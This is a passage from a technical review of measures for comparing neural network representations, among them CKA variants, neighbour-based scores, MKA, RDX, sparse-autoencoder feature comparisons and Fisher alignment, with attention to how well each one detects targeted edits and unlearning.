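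$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\in N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}.$$

The bar means that each row of the inner-product table has its average subtracted, and $A(K,K)$ and $A(L,L)$ use each representation's own neighbours. If all the retained entries within each table were equal, CKNNA would equal the mutual nearest neighbours score. In general it also depends on how similar the neighbours are, so it is intermediate between that measure and CKA.

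The best evidence for these scores comes from the calibration work of Gröger and colleagues, who measured how strongly the similarity between image and language models correlated with the language models' ability. After calibration against shuffled data, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but hardly changed for mutual nearest neighbours (about 0.85) and CKNNA (about 0.87). This stability is an advantage when comparing models of different sizes, but most of the advantage disappears for an edited copy, which has the same width as its original.

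### Narrow kernels and manifold approximation

Another way to make CKA local is to replace inner products with the RBF kernel, $K_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. The score approaches linear CKA when the bandwidth $\sigma$ is large. When $\sigma$ is small, distant pairs have kernel values near zero, so only close pairs contribute to the score.

If the bandwidth is too small, even close pairs get values near zero, and both tables become almost identity matrices, so they match regardless of the data. For 10,000 random points spread evenly over 25 dimensions, with $\sigma$ at a fifth of the median distance, two unrelated representations would score about 0.99. Gröger and colleagues used a small-bandwidth kernel to find that image and language models don't agree on local distances. The finding is plausible, but a kernel this narrow could also hide real agreement.

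Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, avoid a single bandwidth for the whole dataset. Their measure, Manifold-approximated Kernel Alignment (MKA), borrows its table from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For each input, it keeps only the $k$ nearest neighbours and gives them weights that decline with distance beyond the closest one. It then adjusts the rate of decline separately for each input so that every row has the same total, $D$. An isolated point therefore gets no more influence than one in a crowd. Centering each row reduces to subtracting a constant, and the score is

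$$\mathrm{MKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle-D^2}{\sqrt{(\langle K,K\rangle-D^2)(\langle L,L\rangle-D^2)}}.$$

In one test, 500 points started on five concentric rings, which merged in stages until one ring was left. A good measure should give a lower similarity to the original after each merger. CKA's scores did not follow this pattern, while MKA ranked the stages correctly for every neighbourhood size tested. A simpler variant, which restricts an ordinary RBF kernel to nearest neighbours, worked only for small neighbourhoods.

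On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for image models and tied with other local measures on graphs, while CKA again clearly ranked best on language models. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that the simpler nearest-neighbour variant was as good as MKA and often better, so MKA's more elaborate weighting may matter less than the restriction to neighbours. For all these versions, storing the full table takes memory that grows with the square of the number of inputs, but storing only the neighbours takes much less.

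### Finding which inputs moved together or apart

An engineer can't tell from a similarity score what changed. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) proposes a method (RDX) that instead returns groups of inputs that are closer together in one model than in the other.

First, for each input $i$, it ranks all the others by distance in each model. Let $\bar D_A^{ij}$ be the rank of input $j$ in model A. Next, it compares the ranks:

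$$G_{A,B}^{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{\bar D_A^{ij}-\bar D_B^{ij}}{\min(\bar D_A^{ij},\bar D_B^{ij})}\right).$$

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to pairs that at least one model places close together. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a pair ranked 1st in A and 101st in B gets a value of about −1, while a pair ranked 500th in A and 600th in B gets only −0.02. The method then turns $G$ into a table of affinities, $\exp(-\beta G)$, and clusters the inputs so that those in the same group have high affinities with each other. It shows the user a grid of nine images from each group.

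Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on pairs of models with known differences. Some were digit classifiers trained with altered labels, such as one that learned to label every 5 as a 3. In the test closest to a targeted edit, they represented each bird image by 112 scores for features such as back colour, then deleted one score and compared the representations before and after. When they removed "spotted wing", RDX found groups of birds with spotted wings that only the full representation kept together. A standard method that looks for concepts in each representation separately returned nearly identical groups for both, none of them related to wing spots.

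The researchers also measured a success rate, the share of image pairs within the returned groups that are closer in the model that RDX indicated. Random pairs would score about 50%. RDX beat the other methods throughout. For the classifier that merged 3s and 5s, two versions of RDX scored between 63% and 97%, depending on the direction of the comparison and the distance scaling.

This success rate favours RDX because RDX selects pairs for almost exactly the property that the rate measures. The bird images are better evidence because the groups matched a change that RDX was given no information about. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two methods can have the same success rate even when one focuses much better on the known difference.

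RDX took 33 seconds on 5,000 images, the largest set tested, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of images. It always returns the requested number of groups, even if the edit was harmless, so users would need to run it on control edits too. An optional first step linearly transforms one representation to maximise its CKA with the other. This step is best left out when comparing a model with its edited copy, because it could remove part of the difference the edit made. When RDX compared two image models on photographs of maple trees, it found a group of autumn leaves without this step but not with it.

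### Does local mean more sensitive?

Neighbour scores can be far more sensitive to low-variance directions than CKA is. The next table uses the layer with variances 100, 10 and 1 and assumes 10,000 normally distributed inputs. Its neighbour scores are rough estimates for $k=10$.

| Change | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the component with variance 1 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.4 |
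| Delete the components with variance 10 and 1 | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.05 |
| Give a random 1% of inputs unrelated activations | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With this many inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours are so close to it that even the smallest component affects which inputs they are. Deleting that component therefore changes more than half of each list of neighbours.

But the score is also sensitive to noise. It is symmetric, so a layer that had only the first two components and gained a third made of pure noise would also score 0.4 against its original, even if no later layer used that direction. Similarly, if a layer's points are spread evenly over 25 dimensions, the 20th nearest neighbour is only about 3% further away than the 10th, so a slight jitter can reshuffle the list of neighbours while every input stays in roughly the same place.

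The last row shows that neighbour scores don't solve the dilution problem. When an input moves, all the neighbours in its own list are replaced. It also drops out of about $k$ other lists and enters about $k$ new ones, displacing one neighbour from each. The total loss is at most about the full scores of three inputs, whatever the value of $k$, so an edit that moves one prompt in 1,000 lowers the average by at most about 0.003.

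The score also depends on the choice of $k$. In the six-input example, it is 0.67 for $k=1$, 0.58 for $k=2$, 0.78 for $k=3$ and 1 for $k=5$, where every list contains all the other inputs. The data don't determine which $k$ is right, so someone who tries several values could report only the most favourable score. Fixing $k$ in advance, or reporting the scores for the whole range, would prevent this.

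Local scores can also miss a large change. If d, e and f all move 100 units to the right, every input keeps the same two neighbours and the score is exactly 1, while CKA drops to 0.95. Islam and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, moving one of two clusters away from the other. CKA fell and MKA stayed high. They consider this an advantage of MKA because the shape of the data hadn't changed.

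That is reasonable when comparing separately trained networks, but an edit can work by moving a cluster, as unlearning may have done in LLaVA. If the harmful prompts were already each other's nearest neighbours, a neighbour score would show no change. If harmful and safe prompts were evenly mixed beforehand, the score would fall to about 0.5. The per-input Euclidean distances would be large in both cases.

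## Measures that compare directions and features

Distances for each input can identify which inputs' representations an edit moved, but not what changed in them. Other measures describe the directions of the change, the features it adds or removes, or how it would affect further training. Some of these detect differences that linear CKA misses. Others give low-variance directions as little weight as CKA does, and any measure that relies on a learned dictionary of features is limited by the quality of that dictionary.

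### Comparing only what changed

The simplest fix is to subtract the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned model before computing CKA, which removes what the two fine-tuned models inherited from the original. In the earlier merging example, where the two parents had added unrelated features, CKA is 0.990 between the parents' activations but zero between these differences.

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* takes a similar approach with CLIP image models fine-tuned on different tasks. If fine-tuning changed a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, then $\Delta W x$ is what the change adds to the layer's output for an input $x$. The paper feeds the same inputs to every model's $\Delta W$, computes CKA between the results and averages over the attention layers. This leaves out the effects that changes in earlier layers have on a layer.

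CKA was very high between fully fine-tuned models and much lower between models with LoRA adapters, which usually limited each weight change to 16 directions. The paper suggests that LoRA training has to select the few directions that suit each model's task, so the directions differ between models. CKA on the complete activations would probably have hidden much of this contrast, because all the models were fine-tuned from the same original model.

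However, a high CKA between two changes doesn't mean that they point in the same direction. CKA ignores reflections, including reversing the sign of every activation, so a change and its exact opposite have a CKA of 1. This happens in the paper's toy example, where two networks compute $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and all weights start at zero. After training, $W_1$ is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, while $W_2$ is 1 in both. No weighted sum of the weights preserves both networks' predictions. The paper uses this example to show that the cosine between task vectors, which is zero here, can be a misleading guide to merging. But CKA is even more misleading here, because the first-layer changes produce $x$ and $-x$, which have a CKA of 1. The cosine between these two outputs would be −1.

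The paper's merging method, KnOTS, places the weight changes side by side and factorises them together:

$$[\Delta W^{(1)};\dots;\Delta W^{(n)}]=U\Sigma\,[V^{(1)};\dots;V^{(n)}]^\top.$$

It then merges only the $V$ parts, which improved existing merging methods by up to 4.3%. CKA was much higher between the outputs of the $V$ parts than between the outputs of the original changes, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method aligns them. But the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, so $U$ has no effect on CKA, and the whole increase must come from leaving out $\Sigma$, which holds the strength of each direction. CKA on differences therefore still depends heavily on which directions are strong.

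A single edited model gives only one difference, so using CKA requires a second one to compare it with, such as the difference from a harmless control edit. Reporting the size of each difference also helps, because CKA gives the same score to a large change and a tiny one with the same pattern.

### Looking at the change through a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding up the directions of a few active features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret individual features, so comparing them before and after an edit may show what changed as well as how much.

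Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model with 26 layers. He fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks, using 2,000 training examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. He then passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity per token at the end of training, using the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

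| Task | Activations: layers 7, 13, 22 | Features: layers 7, 13, 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 0.874, 0.830, 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.996, 0.993, 0.968 | 0.894, 0.909, 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998, 0.996, 0.980 | 0.898, 0.883, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.995, 0.976 | 0.949, 0.957, 0.873 |

The cosine similarity of the activations never fell below 0.960, while the similarity of the features fell to 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer, possibly from a different dictionary.) This looks like the kind of hidden change that a finer measure should find, but the result doesn't show that CKA would have missed it, because CKA wasn't part of the comparison.

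Chopra didn't center the activations, so part of the contrast may come from the offset they share. If an unchanged offset accounted for 90% of each vector's squared length, a raw cosine of 0.96 would correspond to a centered cosine of 0.6, because $0.9+0.1\times 0.6=0.96$. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before it computes the features, which may remove much of the offset. Centered cosine would therefore be a fairer baseline.

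The autoencoder's thresholds may account for more of the fall. A feature's value is zero unless its input exceeds the feature's threshold $\tau$. If $\tau=1$, a drop in the input from 1.02 to 0.98 reduces the feature's value from 1.02 to 0. Features can also replace one another. A dictionary of 262,144 features for activations with 1,152 dimensions must contain many overlapping directions. If a token's only active feature is replaced by another with nearly the same direction, the cosine between the feature lists falls from 1 to 0, although the rebuilt activation barely changes. Chopra found a similar pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, so it isn't limited to the largest dictionary, but even the smallest has 14 features per dimension.

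A simple control would be to add random noise to the original activations, matching the size of the change from fine-tuning, and measure how far the feature similarity falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the low score would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity more than anything specific to fine-tuning. Comparing the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations would also show how much of the fall comes from swaps between overlapping features.

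The dictionary may also fit the fine-tuned model poorly. Because Chopra kept the autoencoders frozen, a change in the features does show that the model changed, as he argues, but it doesn't reliably show how much. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the old dictionary has no entry for it, so the autoencoder may represent it as an odd mixture of old features or leave it out of the rebuilt activation. Chopra cites earlier evidence that autoencoders can become worse at rebuilding activations after the model is fine-tuned. Reporting the rebuilding error for both models would show how serious the problem is.

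Chopra also split the change in activations into principal directions, which doesn't require a dictionary. At layer 7, a single direction held 68% to 89% of the variance of the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, none of the directions he studied further held more than 33%. The change at layer 7 was therefore much more concentrated, which neither CKA nor an average cosine would reveal. However, a few tokens with extreme activations could produce such a dominant direction. Chopra also centered the change before splitting it, which removes any shift that all tokens share.

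He then moved the original activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. Features with no obvious connection to the task changed in all four models, so he concludes that fine-tuning may not be fully surgical. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with random directions, which would also switch some unrelated features on or off. He also concludes that safety training affects early layers disproportionately. The similarity scores don't support this, since the layer 7 features changed about as much with maths training as with safety training.

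### How a mismatch affects further training

Two models that give the same answers can diverge after further training. This matters for unlearning because people may fine-tune the unlearned model later. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that in a simple case, differences between the models' Gram matrices determine how far the models diverge.

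They freeze everything except the prediction head, the final linear layer that turns activations $\phi(x)$ into outputs. One step of gradient descent on input $i$, with step size $\eta$ and loss gradient $g_i$, changes the output for input $j$ by

$$-\eta\,g_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)\big).$$

The number in brackets is an entry in the uncentered Gram matrix. It measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output for another.

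Now take two models with identical outputs, and let $F_i^+$ and $G_i^+$ be their outputs on all inputs after one update on input $i$. With $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ as the models' uncentered representations, and $K$ and $L$ as their centered Gram matrices, Proposition 3.1 states that

$$\sum_i\frac{\lVert F_i^+-G_i^+\rVert_F^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\lVert\Phi\Phi^\top-\Psi\Psi^\top\rVert_F^2\ \ge\ \lVert K-L\rVert_F^2.$$

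The left side is the total disagreement after one update, adjusted for the size of the updates. The inequality holds because centering can only remove differences.

In the four-input toy layer, for example, the edit changed input c from (3, 3) to (3, 2) and input d from (3, 1) to (3, 2). If the head ignores the second neuron, the original and edited models give the same outputs. Updating both heads on input c then changes the original model's answers to c and d in proportion to $3\times3+3\times3=18$ and $3\times3+3\times1=12$, respectively. In the edited model, both numbers are 13. Only the original model can learn to answer c and d differently, even though linear CKA between the two layers was 0.97.

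This result gives some support to CKA's invariance to rotation, but not to its invariance to scale. If two models have the same outputs and their activations differ only by a rotation, they also respond identically to these updates. Doubling the activations and halving the head's weights also leaves the outputs and CKA unchanged, but it quadruples the effect of every update. The proposition is about the distance between Gram matrices, as in Centered Kernel Distance, and it assumes that the outputs are identical and that only the head is trained.

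### Missing and extraneous features

Dolgova and colleagues show that retraining without a tiny part of the data can produce features that the original model never had, so unlearning may involve adding features as well as removing them. In their constructed example, an easy shortcut predicts every label. A second signal predicts the correct label for the retained examples but the wrong label for the forgotten ones. They scale this signal so that the two groups' effects on training cancel exactly, and the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forgotten examples, the second signal is reliable, and as training continues, the model relies on it so heavily that the shortcut's relative strength approaches zero.

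Training on random labels for the forgotten examples doesn't reproduce this switch. If those examples made up 1% of the data, the shortcut would end up about 50 times as strong as the new feature. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but in some cases it takes almost as long as retraining. The exact cancellation is artificial, but the example shows why unlearning shouldn't always aim for high similarity to the original model.

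To detect both kinds of error, Dolgova and colleagues measure which features of one group of models are missing from another:

1. Train 20 reference models, such as models retrained without the unwanted data, and 20 models to evaluate, such as models unlearned by one method. Run the same inputs through all of them.
2. For each model, find the top $K$ principal components of the layer before the head. Each component has a pattern of scores across the inputs and a strength proportional to its variance.
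3. Group similar patterns from the reference models into clusters. Each cluster is one feature, with an average pattern $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$.
4. For each reference feature, find $\rho_t$, the highest absolute correlation between $c_t$ and any component of any evaluated model.
5. Turn this into a penalty, $d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2}$, which is zero when the correlation reaches a threshold $\gamma$.
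6. Combine the penalties, giving strong features more weight:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

Patterns in a cluster must correlate at or above the 90th percentile of correlations between components of different models, and $\gamma$ is twice that threshold, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose three reference features have strengths 10, 5 and 1, their best correlations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. The penalties are then 0, 0.87 and 1, so $D$ is 0.40. Swapping the two groups gives a measure that detects extraneous features, which the evaluated models have and the reference models lack.

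Appendix F of the paper compares this measure with linear CKA, which combines the same overlaps between components and component strengths into one symmetric number, so it can't distinguish a missing feature from an extraneous one. The distinction matters in the paper's main setting, where retraining caused both kinds of change to about the same extent.

But the new measure is hardly more sensitive to weak features. If the evaluated model keeps some features perfectly and lacks the rest, the formula for deleted components gives $D=\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}^2}$. For the layer with variances 100, 10 and 1, deleting the weakest component gives $D=0.01$, and deleting the two weakest gives 0.10. These values are easier to read than the corresponding CKAs of 0.99995 and 0.995, but they contain the same information. The measure also ignores components outside the top $K$, so it could completely miss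 an edit confined to a low-variance direction.

How well CKA distinguished unlearned models from retrained ones depended on the network. For ViT-Tiny, an image model, retrained models had much higher CKA with one another than any unlearned model had with them. For ResNet-56, retrained models were much less similar to one another, and models unlearned with a method called AMUN had about the same CKA with the reference as another retrained model did. The networks probably differed because the ViT-Tiny runs all started from the same pretrained weights. Comparing groups of 20 models makes the reference more stable, but training that many large language models is too expensive for most people.

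### Do missing features predict anything useful?

In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from ViT-Tiny. They then froze each network and trained a new head on a new task, classifying flower photographs. In the table, $D$ measures which of the retrained models' features are missing on the flower photographs. The last column gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 after they trained a new head on the retained classes.

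| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Missing features, $D$ | Accuracy on flowers | CIFAR-100, fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.3% | 70.8% |
| Original model | – | 0.049 | 89.7% | – |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.7% | 70.3% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% | 70.4% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.5% | 68.1% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% | 67.4% |
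| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% | 66.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% | 66.7% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% | 66.6% |

Methods that lost more of the retrained models' features were generally less accurate on flowers, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between $D$ and flower accuracy across the eight methods. Seven of the methods had nearly eliminated correct answers on the forgotten images, so the differences in transfer could hardly be predicted from accuracy on those images alone.

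However, the last column predicts transfer just as well, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and retraining a head and measuring ordinary test accuracy takes far less computation than comparing groups of 20 networks. Influence unlearning left accuracy on the forgotten images at 100%, yet it had the lowest $D$ and the best transfer, which shows that $D$ on flower photographs measures general damage rather than forgetting.

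The relearning experiment supports comparing features more strongly. The researchers trained the fresh head on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones, then measured its accuracy on all the forgotten images. Methods with a larger feature mismatch on these images deviated further from retraining, except for the original model and influence unlearning, which formed a separate cluster. Representation unlearning had come closest to retraining on the standard accuracy tests, but it had the largest mismatch on the forgotten images and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

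Dolgova and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatches. For each missing feature, they took the retrained model's scores for the corresponding components and added them to the unlearned model's activations as extra coordinates. They removed the components corresponding to extraneous features. They then trained a new head. With SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a dataset of pet photographs, while adding random features did not. Correcting both kinds of mismatch also reduced the gap in relearning. The improvements were similar with three other methods.

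This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the random control for transfer was too weak. Each random feature was a linear combination of activations the head already received, so it gave a linear head no new information. The targeted features came from another network and could contain information the unlearned model lacked. A stricter control would add features from the retrained model that the measure had counted as already present. If those helped much less than the targeted features, the measure would have identified the right features.

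### What activations leave out

How a model changes in further training depends on its errors as well as its activations. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, compares both using Fisher alignment. For one example, the gradient for the head's weights combines the activation $a$ with the error $e$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The Fisher matrix is the average product of this gradient with itself, and Fisher alignment is the cosine between two such matrices. Its numerator is

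$$\langle\mathcal F_1,\mathcal F_2\rangle=\mathbb E\big[(a^\top a')^2(e^\top e')^2\big],$$

where $(a,e)$ comes from a random example of one task and $(a',e')$ from a random example of the other.

CKA uses only activations, and Sweeney proves that two tasks can have identical activations but a Fisher alignment of zero. Fisher alignment therefore cannot be computed from CKA alone. For example, suppose a model has to answer the same question with "Yes" in one task and "True" in another. The activation before the answer is the same in both tasks, but training raises the probability of a different word in each. If the model initially spreads its probability over many words, the output errors for the two tasks are nearly orthogonal.

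He tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, using six pairs of answer words on three datasets. For each target pair, the task was to pick the other pair that would be most useful to train on. Activation similarity was the same for every pair, so it did no better than chance, at 20%. FisherSketch, his fast approximation to Fisher alignment, picked the best pair 66.7% of the time. Similarity of the errors alone did slightly better, at 72.2%. On 100 ordinary text domains, where activations did differ, FisherSketch had no clear advantage, picking the best source 45.7% of the time compared with 46.3% for activation similarity.

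These experiments compare tasks rather than a model and its edited copy. Fisher alignment could detect an edit to only the head, which leaves CKA at exactly 1 in every earlier layer, but comparing the outputs would detect it too. A more promising use is to test whether an edited model would respond differently to further training. Proposition 3.1 covers only models with the same outputs, and therefore the same errors, while Fisher alignment can also compare models whose errors differ.

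### Features that share neurons

Networks may represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so some feature directions must overlap. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the activations as $y=Az$, where $z$ lists the features and the columns of $A$ are their directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA between two networks with the same features is approximately the cosine between $A_1^\top A_1$ and $A_2^\top A_2$. CKA then measures how similarly the feature directions overlap in the two networks.

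If two networks pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons in unrelated random ways, their CKA is only about 0.09. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, tighter packing could make two networks with identical features score lower than two networks with fewer features in common. This is a serious problem when comparing separately trained networks, but it matters less for an edited copy, because the copy starts with the original's packing, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that the two networks pack their features differently.

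For edits, the more common problem is that one feature barely affects the total. Under the same formula, deleting one of 1,000 features packed at random into 100 neurons lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.999. With enough neurons to give every feature its own direction, it would fall only to 0.9995. Comparing the features directly would show that one had disappeared.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing networks through their features, and report that sparse autoencoders increased the measured agreement between pretrained image models in most cases. Some of this increase follows from their training method. They trained each pair of autoencoders jointly, so that one model's features also had to predict the other model's activations, and then measured how well a linear map from those features predicted the same activations.

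Overlapping directions distort individual entries of the Gram matrix too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, split the similarity between two inputs into the features they share, the overlap between different features' directions, and noise. Suppose each input has 20 equally strong features, and the inner product between any two different directions is 0.01. Two inputs with no features in common then have a similarity of 0.2, the same as if they shared a fifth of their features and the directions didn't overlap. Wider networks can arrange their features with less overlap, which may be one reason CKA tends to rise with width. An edited copy has the same width as the original and mostly the same directions, so this bias should affect both models about equally.

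Bangachev and colleagues also found that sparse features typically align better across models than the activations they came from. However, CKA computed on these features still weights them by squared variance. For example, two uncorrelated features might both have value 1 when active, but one is active on half of the inputs (variance 0.25) and the other on one input in 1,000 (variance about 0.001). The common feature then counts about 60,000 times as much in CKA. A targeted edit is likely to affect rare features, so it is better to compare features one at a time, on inputs where they should be active.

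A comparison of single features depends on the dictionary, and each way of training one has a drawback. A dictionary trained only on the original model can miss features that the edit created. Training a separate dictionary for each model adds another source of variation, because autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, as Liu and colleagues note. One dictionary trained on both models' activations avoids that variation, but a feature that appears on only a few inputs may contribute too little to the training loss to be learned.

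Repeating the comparison with a second dictionary would show which differences appear with both. One can test whether a feature contributes to the changed behaviour by restoring its original value in the edited model and checking whether the old behaviour returns.
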